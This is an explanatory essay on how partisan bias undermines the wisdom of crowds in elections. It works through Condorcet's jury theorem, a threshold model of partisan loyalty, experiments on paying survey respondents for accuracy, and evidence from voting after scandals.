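# Partisan bias and the wisdom of crowds: when votes fail to find the better candidate

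## Why large groups are expected to judge well, and which errors cancel

The wisdom of crowds is the idea that many people together, by voting or averaging their estimates, can judge better than most of them could alone. Individual mistakes that point in different directions offset one another in the total. Political philosophers use this idea in epistemic arguments for democracy, which defend majority rule by claiming that it tends to find good answers, in addition to treating citizens as equals.

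The wisdom of crowds is harder to apply to elections, because many voters have a stake in the result. A partisan voter gains if one party's candidate wins, whatever the candidates' quality. Quality here means what a candidate offers all voters alike, such as competence or honesty. A partisan may know that the rival candidate is more competent and still vote against them. An unaligned voter has no party stake and wants the better candidate to win. Since the 1990s, economists and political scientists have studied voting as a strategic act. Much of what they have found depends on a fact that popular versions of the argument leave out, which is that only some errors cancel in a large count.

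### Condorcet's theorem

The mathematical core of the argument is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives the modern version. A group of n people, with n odd to prevent ties, chooses between two options by majority vote. One option is better, regardless of what the group decides. Every voter has the same probability p of picking the better option, and p is greater than one half. The votes are independent, so knowing whether one voter was right doesn't help predict whether another was. Under these assumptions, a larger group is more likely to have a correct majority, and that probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

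Three voters are enough to show the mechanism. Let p be 0.55. The majority is right if all three voters are right, which has probability 0.55³, or about 0.166. It is also right if exactly two are, which can happen in three ways and has probability 3 × 0.55² × 0.45, or about 0.408. The sum is 0.575, already a little better than one voter's 0.55. For n voters the same sum runs over every possible correct majority:

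P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. The gain from numbers is large:

| Voters | Majority right if p = 0.55 | Majority right if p = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 3 | 57.5% | 42.5% |
| 101 | 84.4% | 15.6% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The right-hand column applies the same arithmetic to voters who are right less than half the time. A voter who is right 45% of the time is only slightly worse than a coin toss, yet a majority of 1,001 such voters picks the worse option more than 999 times in 1,000. By the law of large numbers, the share of correct votes settles near p, the chance that each voter is right, so a large electorate magnifies a small disadvantage as well as a small advantage.

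Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, show that under the classical theorem, a group of 100,000 people who are each right with probability p = 0.51 would be right with a probability of about 0.99999999987. They take this as a sign that something is wrong with the premises, since no real democracy is nearly infallible. They also point out that the theorem assumes, without stating it, that people vote sincerely, so that each vote matches the voter's private judgment.

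### Averages, and the part of an error that numbers leave alone

Voters sometimes give a number instead of a choice, as when they rate a candidate's competence from 0 to 100. A parallel result covers the average of their ratings. Suppose that the true value is θ and that voter i reports θ + b + eᵢ. The term b is the bias, the part of the error that all the voters have in common. The term eᵢ is voter i's own error, which averages zero, has variance σ² and is independent of everyone else's. The average of n reports then misses the truth by b plus the average of the individual errors. Squaring that sum gives b², a cross term whose expectation is zero, and the square of the averaged individual errors, whose expectation is σ²/n. Hence:

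expected squared error = b² + σ²/n

As the number of voters n grows, only the σ²/n part of the expected squared error shrinks. If voters share a bias of 5 points and their individual errors have a standard deviation of 20, the root-mean-square error is 20.6 points for one voter, 5.4 for the average of a hundred, and 5.0 for the average of ten thousand. Adding more voters can't reduce it below 5. In Francis Galton's ox-weighing contest, the standard example of a crowd judging well, the middle guess came within 0.8% of the true weight because the guesses fell on both sides of it.

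Independence matters here as much as the absence of bias. If individual errors have an average covariance of c, which measures how much they move together, the variance of the average error is no longer σ²/n but σ²/n + (1 − 1/n)c, which approaches c as n grows. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proved that under mild conditions a suitable voting rule still converges on the right answer when voters are correlated, as long as the average covariance becomes small as the population grows. This condition can hold when friends influence one another, if the social network is not too dense, but it does not hold when a falsehood reaches the whole country.

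### One election, three kinds of error

A town of 1,001 voters has to choose between two candidates for mayor, Hale and Brandt. Hale is the better administrator. Each voter has a private signal, meaning some noisy evidence of their own, such as a conversation or a memory of a badly run department. The signal points to Hale with probability 0.55.

If all voters follow their signals, and the signals mislead them independently, their mistakes are random errors. About 450 people vote for the worse candidate, but Hale still gets about 551 votes and wins 99.9% of such elections.

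Suppose the local newspaper misreads an audit and blames Hale for Brandt's overspending. Every voter sees the story, and the chance that a voter judges correctly falls to 0.45. This is a shared error, a mistake that many voters make in the same direction because it has a common source. Hale almost certainly loses, and adding another thousand readers of the same newspaper would make the defeat more certain. As Pivato recounts, Franz Dietrich and Christian List made the general point in 2004 that if all voters draw on a small set of unreliable sources, even a very large electorate is no more reliable than those sources.

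Strategic distortion can occur without any falsehood. Suppose the newspaper reports the audit correctly, but 200 of the voters are partisans of Brandt. Their signals are as good as anyone's, so about 110 of them privately think Hale is the better administrator, but all 200 vote for Brandt. The other 801 follow their signals and give Hale about 441 votes, against some 560 for Brandt. An honest poll on who would run the town better would still favour Hale by about 551 to 450, so the voters have the knowledge to choose the better candidate but don't use it. In the town that believed the false story, the same poll would have favoured Brandt, because the voters there lacked that knowledge.

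Some cases are hard to place in either category. A partisan may sincerely come to believe that Brandt is competent because the belief is agreeable. The vote then matches the voter's judgment, so the mistake is a shared error, even though it comes from a party motive.

The distinction matters because a strategic distortion depends on what the voter can gain by it, which depends largely on the voting rule. Suppose the town replaces the single vote with ratings from 0 to 10 and elects the candidate with the higher total. An unaligned voter who honestly rates Hale 7 and Brandt 5 adds two points to Hale's lead. A partisan of Brandt who privately agrees with those ratings does best to give Hale 0 and Brandt 10, which cuts the lead by ten points. One partisan now offsets five such honest voters, compared with one under the single vote. The false newspaper story, however, would mislead its readers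 about Hale under either ballot.

*Information Aggregation and Voting Behavior in Elections*, an article in the journal Econometrica, analyses two-candidate elections in which each voter has noisy private information. In the model's equilibrium, where no voter gains by changing only their own strategy, how people vote depends largely on the electoral rule, such as the share of the vote a candidate needs to win. Under some rules, even voters who agree about the aim do better to vote against their own evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that carefully adjusting the rule can make sincere voting rational again. Changing the rule can therefore create or remove a strategic distortion without changing anybody's beliefs.

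### The miracle of aggregation and Caplan's objection

Scholars have long disputed how closely real electorates resemble the town with random errors, and the dispute began with evidence that voters know very little. The economist Bryan Caplan collects some of this evidence in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2006): about half of Americans do not know that each state has two senators, and over half cannot name their own member of Congress. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that citizens' opinions were loosely organised and unstable. By the time he returned to the subject in a 1990 essay on how information is spread across the public, a defence of poorly informed electorates had taken shape.

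Caplan sets out this argument, called the miracle of aggregation, fairly before attacking it. Suppose 99% of voters know nothing and choose at random, while 1% are well informed. The random votes split almost evenly, giving each candidate about 49.5% of the total, so the informed 1% decide the election, and the result is the same as if every voter were informed. This is more reliable in larger electorates. If the informed all favour the better candidate, that candidate wins only about 84% of the time with 10,000 voters, because the random votes rarely split exactly, but practically always with a million.

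The best-known evidence for this defence of large groups comes from opinion polls. In *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public*, Page and Shapiro (1988) examined 1,128 policy questions that pollsters had put to Americans more than once. On 58% of them, collective opinion moved by less than six percentage points. Page and Shapiro explain that the public can be steady even when individuals are not, because measurement errors and temporary changes of mind in opposite directions cancel across many respondents. They connect this with Condorcet's argument that a majority of independent people, each with a reasonable chance of being right, is more likely to be right than any one of them. Miller, a political scientist, adds that a poorly informed voter may already be quite likely to choose correctly between two candidates, because the first few bits of information help the most.

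Steadiness is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because a public with a constant shared error would also give steady answers. Page and Shapiro devoted part of their paper to this danger, warning that official deception and slanted news could mislead the public as a whole, especially in foreign affairs.

Caplan objects that voters' errors are systematic, so they add up instead of cancelling as the "miracle of aggregation" requires. His short essay *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (Cato Unbound, 2006), which shares its title with his book, cites a survey in which 41% of Americans named foreign aid as one of the two biggest items in the federal budget, while 14% named Social Security. That error can be checked against budget figures. For beliefs that can't be checked this way, Caplan compares the public with economists. Asked why the economy was not doing better, 47% of non-economists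 called "too many immigrants" a major reason, while 80% of economists said it was no reason at all. Adjusting for income, job security, gender and race narrowed the gap between the two groups only a little, and adjusting for party and ideology widened it slightly.

How much bias the miracle of aggregation can withstand depends on the share of informed voters. Suppose a share s of the electorate is informed and votes for the better candidate, while each of the rest chooses that candidate with probability ½ − d, where d is their tilt towards the worse one. The better candidate has a majority, in expectation, as long as d is smaller than s / (2(1 − s)). With 1% informed, a tilt of about half a percentage point is enough to overturn the result. With 20% informed, the rest can tilt by up to 12.5 points. Caplan (2008) concedes in a footnote to *Majorities Against Utility* that a biased electorate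 can still choose well between a few fixed options if the bias is not too severe. When parties can adjust a policy by degrees, as with a tariff, even a small bias moves the outcome.

The objection shows only a limited amount about candidates, because Caplan's data concern beliefs about economics and are judged against the views of economists, who can be wrong, as Caplan admits. The errors in those surveys are also not mainly partisan, since party does not account for the gap. A vote is pivotal, meaning that it changes the result, only when the other votes are tied or one apart. In Caplan's example, a mistaken policy costs each citizen $1,000 and the chance of casting the deciding vote is 0.1%, so a voter pays on average only $1 for holding on to a comforting falsehood. Caplan's voters are therefore careless because their votes almost never matter, whereas strategic voters adjust their judgments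 to suit the rare case in which their votes do matter.

### Fallible, but better than small groups

Condorcet's independence premise fails when common causes push voters in the same direction, even if the voters never talk to each other. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's example, a government asks economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming. The economists do not communicate, but they read the same figures and rely on the same theories, so figures that mislead one of them probably mislead most.

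If we hold fixed every influence that voters share, their remaining errors are independent. But in some of the circumstances we might hold fixed, such as a misleading audit, each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, which violates the premise of competence. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, call this a fundamental tension between independence and competence, because the two premises are not plausible together whatever we hold fixed.

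They therefore make a weaker assumption. Voters need not be competent on every problem, but their competence must tend to exceed one half, which means that for every amount ε, a competence of ½ + ε is at least as likely as one of ½ − ε. They also assume that all voters are equally competent on any given problem. Under these assumptions, larger groups are more reliable than smaller ones, but their reliability approaches a limit below 1. The limit is the probability that voters do better than chance on the problem, plus half the probability that they do exactly as well as chance.

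The mayoral election illustrates both parts of that conclusion. Suppose the newspaper misreports the audit in one election out of five, so that each voter's chance of being right, p, is 0.55 four times in five and 0.45 otherwise. A single voter is then right 53% of the time, a group of 101 about 71%, and the whole town about 80%. Adding more voters cannot raise accuracy above 80%, because a large electorate will almost always choose the wrong candidate when the newspaper misreports the audit.

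When the tendency condition fails, a large group can do worse than a single voter. Dietrich and Spiekermann give an example in which half of all problems are easy, with each voter right 99% of the time, and half are slightly misleading, with each voter right 49% of the time. One voter alone is right 74% of the time. A very large group gets every easy problem right and every misleading one wrong, so it is right only half the time. Larger groups can also do worse if the added members are less competent than the existing ones.

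Dietrich and Spiekermann deliberately leave strategic voting aside, and suggest that readers who doubt that votes are sincere can treat the theorem as one about private judgments. Read that way, it is somewhat reassuring about the town with 200 partisans, where most people privately judge Hale correctly, but not about the vote count.

### Three standards of success

"The electorate got it right" has one meaning when every voter wants the better candidate to win, but several when some voters are partisan. The first is that the better candidate wins, which is the standard in Condorcet's theorem. The second is that the informed-majority winner wins, meaning the candidate who would win if every voter knew the truth about quality and kept their party stake. Theorists call it information aggregation when the result almost surely matches this candidate as the electorate grows. The third, which demands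 the most of individuals, is that each voter votes as they would with full knowledge.

In a town of five voters, Hale is again the better candidate. Three of the voters belong to Brandt's party and would vote for Brandt even if they knew exactly how much better Hale is, so Brandt wins however the two unaligned voters vote.

| What happens | Result | Better candidate wins | Informed-majority winner wins | Every vote as with full knowledge |
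|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody makes a mistake | Brandt 3–2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| One partisan overestimates Hale's advantage and crosses over | Hale 3–2 | Yes | No | No |
| One partisan crosses over and one unaligned voter misjudges Hale | Brandt 3–2 | No | Yes | No |

If everyone votes as they would with full knowledge, the informed-majority winner wins. That candidate can also win when some people vote mistakenly, because two mistakes in opposite directions leave the totals unchanged. A mistake can even help the better candidate, as when a partisan who would otherwise vote for the worse candidate crosses over.

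Much of the disagreement about voters is partly about which standard to apply. *Information Aggregation and Voting Behavior in Elections* finds that large elections pick the candidate who would have won if everyone's private information had been common knowledge. That is close to the informed-majority standard, and the more competent candidate can still lose. In The Wilson Quarterly's *The Irrational Electorate*, the political scientist Larry Bartels recalls his 1996 study of the presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. It compared the votes of well-informed and less-informed people with similar characteristics to estimate how each person would have voted if "fully informed". The average gap between a person's actual and fully informed chance of supporting a candidate was about ten percentage points. The gap was much smaller in the national total, where opposite deviations offset one another.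 Caplan, who relies on similar studies of policy opinions, grants that they take people's values as given and do not show whether a policy is bad in some more objective sense.

The informed-majority standard also has a weakness. It counts how many people an outcome suits but ignores how much it matters to them, a problem the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises about majority standards in general. In the town of five, Brandt would be the informed-majority winner even if Brandt's three supporters gained very little from the victory and the two unaligned voters lost a great deal from a badly run town.

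## Why partisans distort their judgment of candidates, and by how much

A short calculation shows how large a party stake keeps voters such as Brandt's three supporters loyal to a candidate they know is weaker, and how little we can learn about the candidates from such votes.

### The partisan's threshold

Suppose a voter gains B when their party wins and loses B when it loses, with B in the same units as quality. Let g be the voter's estimate of the quality gap, meaning the rival candidate's quality minus that of their own party's candidate. A win for the rival would give the voter g in extra quality but would move their party stake from +B to −B, a loss of 2B. The voter therefore backs their own party as long as

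g < 2B

and crosses over only when the estimated gap is larger than 2B. An unaligned voter has a B of zero, so any positive gap is enough.

Suppose everyone in the town rates Hale's competence at 7 out of 10 and Brandt's at 5. A supporter of Brandt with B = 1 is indifferent between them. One with B = 1.5 votes for Brandt and would switch only if the gap exceeded 3 points. A supporter with B above 5 would never vote for Hale, because the gap would have to exceed 10 points, the most this scale allows.

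These voters may see the candidates as clearly as anyone, and B may stand for things that matter a great deal to them, such as the taxes they will pay or the schools their children will attend. Given what they want, they are right to vote for Brandt. But Condorcet's theorem assumes that every voter is trying to pick the better candidate, and these voters are choosing on other grounds.

The stake can also be very small if the evidence is weak. Suppose a voter knows that one candidate is 4 points better but doesn't know which, then receives a private signal that is right 55% of the time. If the signal favours the rival, the estimated gap is 0.55 × 4 − 0.45 × 4, which is only 0.4 points, and a B of 0.25 is enough to keep the voter loyal. If the signal were right 90% of the time, the estimated gap would be 3.2 points and the voter would need a B above 1.6 to stay loyal. A mild partisan with poor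 information and a strong partisan with good information can therefore vote the same way.

How much we can learn from such a vote depends on its direction. Suppose voters' estimates of the gap scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of 4 points. Compare unaligned voters with Brandt supporters whose B is 3, so they cross over at a gap of 6.

| | Chance of voting for Hale if Hale is 2 points better | Chance of voting for Hale if Brandt is 2 points better |
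|---|---|---|
| Unaligned voter | 69% | 31% |
| Supporter of Brandt, B = 3 | 16% | 2% |

An unaligned voter is 2.2 times as likely to vote for Brandt when Brandt is the better candidate as when Hale is, so that vote is useful evidence. A Brandt supporter is only 1.2 times as likely to do so, which makes the vote nearly useless as evidence. But a Brandt supporter is about seven times as likely to vote for Hale when Hale is better as when Brandt is. Votes against one's own party are the most informative in the town, and an ordinary count gives them no extra weight because ballots do not show who cast them.

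Voters can be just as loyal when they have no stake in their party winning. In the model in *Partisan Voting Under Uncertainty* (Yang, 2024), everyone wants the better candidate, but voters know only that the accuracy of their private signals lies within some range. Party supporters vote for their own party unless the rival comes out ahead at every accuracy in that range. Since a vote matters only when the others are nearly tied, supporters must consider what a near-tie would imply about the candidates, which depends heavily on the accuracy they assume. In a large electorate, some accuracy in the range always favours their own party, so they never switch. If people can abstain, supporters may respond to evidence, but they become completely loyal again once the other party's supporters make up at least a third of the electorate.

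In the threshold model, supporters desert their candidate only if the gap between the candidates is large, whereas in Yang's model they desert only if the evidence is clear on every reading. Yang reports that in 2020 Donald Trump won 92% of Republicans and Republican leaners, and Joe Biden won 94% of Democrats and Democratic leaners. These figures fit either model, but they are also what we would see if most of these voters simply thought their own candidate was better.

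### Three motives behind the same vote

A Brandt supporter who has read the newspaper's audit may still vote for Brandt for any of three reasons. The first is the weighing described above, in which the voter accepts that Hale is better but thinks the gap is too small to outweigh the party stake. This is strategic distortion, because the voter is trying to affect the result. The second is cheering, the satisfaction of siding with one's team whether or not it changes anything, which political scientists call expressive responding when it occurs in surveys. The third is motivated reasoning, in which the voter sincerely comes to believe that Brandt is better because they want to believe it.

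Cheering adds one term to the calculation. Let e be the satisfaction of voting for one's own party regardless of the result, and π the probability that the vote is pivotal. The party stake and the quality gap count only when the vote is pivotal, so the voter stays loyal as long as π(2B − g) + e is positive, which means

g < 2B + e/π

Without cheering, the threshold doesn't depend on π, so a closer race leaves it unchanged. With cheering, a closer race can change it a great deal. Suppose B = 3 and e is only 0.01. If the chance of casting the deciding vote is one in a thousand, the threshold is 16 points, and the voter will never cross over. If the chance is one in a hundred, the threshold falls to 7. A voter who is disgusted with their own party's candidate has a negative e, so a closer race raises the threshold. With e = −0.004, the threshold is 2 points in the safer race and 5.6 in the closer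 one, so the voter protests when it is harmless and returns to the party when the seat is at risk.

Here is how each motive should respond to a change in the voter's circumstances:

| Motive | Payment for a correct answer about quality | Secrecy | A closer race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing party against quality | No effect, since the belief is already accurate | No effect, since the gain comes from the result | No effect on the threshold |
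| Cheering | Weakens it, because a false answer now costs money | Weakens only the part meant for an audience | Weakens it |
| Sincere motivated belief | Little effect, unless payment makes people think harder | No effect | Little effect, unless the stakes make people think harder |

In practice, these predictions are harder to tell apart. A voter who weighs party against quality may still misstate the quality gap to a pollster to sway public opinion, and payment would discourage that too. Also, as Bullock and Lenz (2019) stress in *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, people often have no settled belief to report and construct an answer on the spot. A Democrat who doesn't know the unemployment rate may reason that it must be high because a Republican is president. Payment might prompt a more careful guess, and the change would look the same as a cheerleader starting to answer honestly.

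Experiments have isolated both cheering and motivated reasoning. Schaffner and Luks (2018) showed Americans photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's and Donald Trump's inaugurations and asked which crowd was larger. About 15% of Republicans picked the smaller Trump crowd, against 4% of Democrats. Answering takes no knowledge or inference, so the difference is hard to explain except as cheering. The difference is also small, since most Republicans answered correctly.

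In *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, Ditto, Liu, Clark and colleagues (2018) pooled 51 experiments on motivated reasoning, with over 18,000 participants. They found that people on both the left and the right rate the same information more favourably when it supports their own political side. Some of this could be reasonable. A person with good grounds for trusting their party should doubt a report that contradicts those grounds, just as a doctor doubts one odd test result. The experiments show that partisans judge identical evidence differently, which is enough to produce shared errors, but they can't always distinguish prejudice from prior knowledge.

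### What happens when accuracy pays

In 1988, at the end of Ronald Reagan's presidency, a national survey asked Americans whether unemployment had got better or worse since 1980. The rate had fallen from 7.1% to 5.5%. Over 80% of strong Republicans said it had improved, but only about 30% of strong Democrats did. If answers like these are sincere, voters hold different beliefs about the facts when they judge a party's record. Several teams have tested whether such answers are sincere by paying respondents to answer correctly.

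Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, ran two experiments on nationally representative samples, with 618 people in 2004 and 1,511 in 2008. Participants in each answered five questions about matters such as the unemployment rate, the federal debt and the share of people without health insurance. A random group was offered $1 per correct answer in the first experiment and $2 in the second, and time limits discouraged people from looking things up. The researchers called an error congenial if it flattered the respondent's party and uncongenial if it flattered the other party, and they measured partisan bias as the share of answers that were congenial errors minus the share that were uncongenial errors. Without payment, these shares were 39.6% and 28.1%, a bias of 11.5 points. Payment cut the bias nearly in half, to 6.1 points. This reduction of 5.4 points has a standard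 error of 2.6, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to about ten points.

In 2008 Prior and colleagues gave another group no money, only a message that it was "really important" to answer as accurately as possible. Bias fell from 9.9 points to 3.4, about as much as with payment. Accuracy hardly changed, with 33.5% of answers correct among people who read the message and 33.2% among those who didn't. But the errors of people who read it now went against their own party nearly as often as for it. That helps a crowd much more than an individual, because errors cancel in a large count only when they are balanced.

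For half the 2008 respondents, the experiment's questions mentioned President Bush by name. These respondents tended to show more bias, and the appeal and the payments were about half as effective for them, although this difference in effectiveness was not statistically significant. If the pattern is real, it is harder to encourage accuracy when people are thinking about a politician, as they are when they vote.

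Bullock, Gerber, Hill and Huber (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, reached a similar result with different questions and samples, one from a 2008 election survey and one from an online labour market in 2012. Paying for correct answers removed slightly more than half of the gap between Democrats and Republicans. This slightly overstates the effect of payment, because they left out questions on which unpaid partisans did not differ. In the second experiment they also paid people for admitting that they didn't know, and the gap shrank further. Suppose a question has three options and a correct answer earns $1. Someone with no idea expects about 33 cents from any option, so choosing the one that favours their party costs nothing. If "don't know" earns 40 cents, the same choice costs about 7 cents. Part of the gap that remains when paying only for correct answers therefore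 comes from people who are aware that they don't know the answer.

Peterson and Iyengar (2021) found partisan beliefs harder to change. In *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information‐Seeking Behavior*, they offered half their respondents $0.50 for each correct answer and let everyone consult partisan, expert or mainstream news sources before answering. The topics, which included climate change, voter fraud and firearm sales as well as unemployment, were more heated than the earlier economic statistics. Payment reduced the partisan divide by about a third but made no real difference to which sources people chose. We might expect people who knew the right answer and were only cheering for their party to seek out neutral information once money was at stake, so Peterson and Iyengar concluded that most of the disagreement was genuine.

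Fifty cents is not much money, and Peterson acknowledged in PsyPost's *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* that the divide might shrink further on topics where errors have serious consequences. In July 2020, for *Partisan reasoning in a high stakes environment*, the same two researchers asked about one such topic, COVID-19, and made wrong answers cost money, but the divide persisted. Partisans disagreed less if they were worried about catching the virus, but older people, who were in the most danger, disagreed more.

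### How much of the gap is cheering

Paying people for correct answers works only if both sides accept how the answers are judged. Offering a Republican $1 for the official result of a disputed election mostly tests whether they will repeat what the researchers think. Graham and Yair (2023) faced this problem when they studied the belief that fraud decided the 2020 presidential election. They first encouraged people to be honest, but this changed Republicans' answers by no more than two percentage points on any measure, and three of the five estimates were in the opposite direction from the one expected. They also designed a bet on future events, whose outcomes nobody could look up yet.

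Rholes and Wabitsch (2026), in *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, applied the same principle to inflation. They asked about 1,000 Americans in September 2024 and about 1,000 in March 2025, before and after Trump returned to office, to forecast inflation over the following year. Some people received a fixed $4 a year later, while others could earn up to $10 depending on their forecast's accuracy. Among those with fixed pay, Democrats' average forecast rose from 1.7% to 11.6% between the surveys, while Republicans' fell from 6.0% to −2.1%. Paying for accuracy cut the partisan gap in the distribution of forecasts by about 70%, and the parties' averages no longer differed significantly.

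But forecasts may be unusually easy to correct. Participants saw the Federal Reserve's projections partway through the survey, so someone who wanted the $10 could adopt a professional forecast without believing it. The 70% is therefore better read as an upper limit on cheering about inflation than as an estimate of it.

| Experiment | Payment | Questions | Partisan gap removed |
|---|---|---|---|
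| Prior and colleagues | $1 or $2 per correct answer | Economic statistics | Nearly half |
| Bullock and colleagues | Small payments for correct answers | Political facts on which unpaid partisans differed | Slightly more than half |
| Peterson and Iyengar | $0.50 per correct answer | Contested topics such as climate and voter fraud | About a third |
| Rholes and Wabitsch | Up to $10 for an accurate forecast | Inflation over the next year | About 70% |

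These studies measure the gap in different ways, so their percentages are only roughly comparable. The best overall figure comes from Matthew Graham's *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias*, which reanalyses the original data of 44 American studies with 242 questions. On average, treatments meant to reduce expressive responding removed about 25% of the partisan gap, and payment removed about a third. The gap was modest even though researchers had mostly picked questions on which they expected partisans to differ. The parties' answers were about 19% of the answer scale apart without treatment and about 14% apart with it.

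Graham's reanalysis also weakens the usual explanations. If people were cheering for their party or bending their guesses to suit it, strong partisans should do so more than weak ones, and educated people more than others, because they know which answer helps which side. Graham found neither pattern. Prior and colleagues had found that accuracy incentives worked mainly on people who knew a lot about politics. Both results can be right, since education is only a rough proxy for political knowledge, but the mechanism remains unclear.

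Judgments of candidates may be harder to correct than answers about the statistics in these experiments. *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) describes another study, in which Graham found evidence that the partisan gap in Americans' views of the economy after the 2024 election may reflect sincere differences of judgment. Whether the economy is doing well is a broader question than what the inflation rate will be, and it leaves more room for honest disagreement. Using Gallup's daily surveys, Zilinsky and Bisbee (2025) found that questions about society as a whole draw more partisan answers than questions about people's own finances. Whether a candidate is competent is also a broad question about public life, and there is no official figure that would let researchers pay for the right answer. None of the paid experiments asked it, so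 their results are at best indirect evidence about candidates.

Researchers also disagree about whether paid or unpaid survey answers better resemble voting. Prior and colleagues call their result good news for democracy, since partisans who know awkward facts can draw on them when they vote. Caplan welcomed the experiment by Bullock and colleagues for nearly the opposite reason. He argues that voters resemble the unpaid respondents because they lose almost nothing by indulging a party loyalty, as in his example of the mistaken policy. The formula with e/π supports Caplan as far as incentives go, since a tiny taste for cheering can outweigh any quality gap when the chance of casting the deciding vote is remote. It does not establish that people who cheer in surveys also cheer in the voting booth, where no pollster is listening. Evidence that unpaid beliefs correlate more strongly with vote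 choice than paid ones do doesn't settle the question, because people who have already chosen a party would give answers that suit it.

### Party against honesty in real elections

Elections after a scandal are closer to the choice partisans actually face, because voters learn something bad about a particular candidate while the party stays the same. In May 2009 a British newspaper published leaked records of the expenses that members of Parliament (MPs) had claimed from public funds, many of them extravagant or improper. In surveys, 80% of voters agreed that the MPs involved should resign. Several teams estimated the electoral penalty for those who stood again in 2010. Eggers and Fisher (2011) put it at only about 1.5% in *Electoral Accountability and the UK Parliamentary Expenses Scandal*.

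The threshold helps to explain how such strong disapproval can change so few votes. A scandal changes a supporter's vote only if it pushes their estimated gap past 2B. Suppose supporters' estimates centre on zero with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the scandal raises every estimate by 2. If B is 3, the share who cross over rises from 7% to 16%. If B is 5, it rises from 0.6% to 2.3%. The scandal lowers supporters' opinion of the candidate by the same amount in both cases, but the increase in the share who cross over is more than five times as large when the stake is smaller.

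Eggers (2014), in *Partisanship and Electoral Accountability*, found that implicated MPs lost less support in constituencies where the local contest had higher partisan stakes. MPs in those constituencies were also more likely to be implicated, which suggests that they had felt safer. If so, partisanship both hides a candidate's faults in the vote count and weakens the candidate's reason to behave well. However, constituencies with high partisan stakes may differ in other ways that affect both how MPs behave and how voters react.

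The small electoral penalty also understates the punishment. Larcinese and Sircar (2017), in *Crime and punishment the British way*, found that most corrupt politicians left before the election, so estimates based on the MPs who stood again miss the worst offenders.

Larcinese and Sircar found partisan bias in both voting and perception. Voters thought MPs from their own party were less involved in the scandal than other people did. An LSE blog article drawing on the British Election Study says that voters weigh an MP's honesty against ideology and also underestimate bad news about their own side. This makes Eggers's result harder to interpret, because voters in high-stakes constituencies may have known the facts and forgiven their MPs, or they may have been less willing to believe the facts, and the election returns look the same either way.

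The same ambiguity affects the best-known experiment on party loyalty and undemocratic conduct. Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, asked Americans to choose between pairs of invented candidates, some of whom supported measures such as ignoring unfavourable court rulings. They varied party, policies and personal details at random to measure how each affected a candidate's support. An undemocratic position lost a candidate about 12% of the vote on average, but only about 3.5% in the match-ups most like real elections, where party and policy usually favour the same candidate. Only about one respondent in eight was willing to desert their own party's candidate over such a position. The real figure may be lower, since respondents give up nothing by defending democracy in a survey.

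Graham and Svolik interpret most of this as a trade-off in which voters value democracy but value their party and its policies more, which corresponds to a large B. They also found that partisans punish the other side's candidates more readily than their own. Krishnarajan (2023), in *Rationalizing Democracy*, disputes that voters make this trade-off deliberately. In survey experiments in the United States and 22 other democracies, people tended to regard undemocratic behaviour as democratic when it advanced policies they liked, and to see nonexistent violations when they disliked the policies. On that account, many loyal voters don't knowingly choose their party over democracy, because they don't think their candidate has violated democratic principles.

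Researchers can tell the two accounts apart by asking people to rate the candidates separately from their vote. A voter who weighs party against quality should rate Hale above Brandt but still vote for Brandt, and should eventually switch to Hale if new evidence widens the gap. A voter who reasons from loyalty should rate Brandt higher, and may respond to a damaging audit only by concluding that the auditors are biased.

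## What partisan votes do to the count as the electorate grows

Loyal partisans' votes count the same whatever their motives, so we can set motives aside and ask how many people vote for their party regardless of what they learn. We also assume that nobody adjusts their vote to what other people are doing.

### A condition for fixed partisans

Let a share a of the electorate always vote for party A and a share b always vote for party B. The remaining share c are responsive voters, who each vote for the better candidate with probability p, independently of one another. If A's candidate is better, that candidate expects a + cp of the vote and the rival expects b + c(1 − p). The better candidate leads if

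a + cp > b + c(1 − p), or equivalently c(2p − 1) > b − a

If B's candidate is better, the same steps give c(2p − 1) > a − b. A large electorate can pick the better candidate, whichever one it is, only if both inequalities hold:

c(2p − 1) > |a − b|

The left-hand side is the usable margin, the lead that responsive voters give the better candidate. The right-hand side is the gap between the two blocs of partisans. In the town of 1,001 voters with 200 partisans of Brandt and none of Hale, responsive voters make up 80% of the electorate and are right 55% of the time. The usable margin is 8 points and the gap is 20, so Hale loses. Just 91 partisans would have been enough for an expected tie, because the other 910 voters give Hale an expected lead of 91 votes.

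Suppose both candidates have partisans. In a balanced town, 30% always vote for each party and 40% are responsive, with p still at 0.55. The usable margin is 4 points and the gap is zero, so the better candidate's expected share is 30 + 0.55 × 40 = 52% of the vote. In a lopsided town, 28% always vote for the better candidate's party, 33% always vote against it and 39% are responsive. The usable margin is 3.9 points but the gap is 5, so the better candidate's expected share is 28 + 0.55 × 39 = 49.45%.

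We can calculate each candidate's chance of winning from these expected shares by treating each voter as a random draw from a population with those proportions. Among 1,001 voters in the balanced town, the better candidate averages 520.5 votes, with a standard deviation of √(1,001 × 0.52 × 0.48), or 15.8. The better candidate gets the 501 votes needed for a majority about 90% of the time. In the lopsided town, the average is 495.0 with the same standard deviation, and the better candidate wins about 36% of the time. With 100,001 voters, the lopsided town's better candidate averages 550 votes short of a majority, and the standard deviation is only 158, so the chance of winning is about 0.03%.

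| Voters | Balanced town: better candidate wins | Lopsided town: better candidate wins if they belong to the smaller party | Lopsided town: better candidate wins if they are equally likely to belong to either party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 49% | 52% |
| 101 | 66% | 46% | 64% |
| 1,001 | 90% | 36% | 68% |
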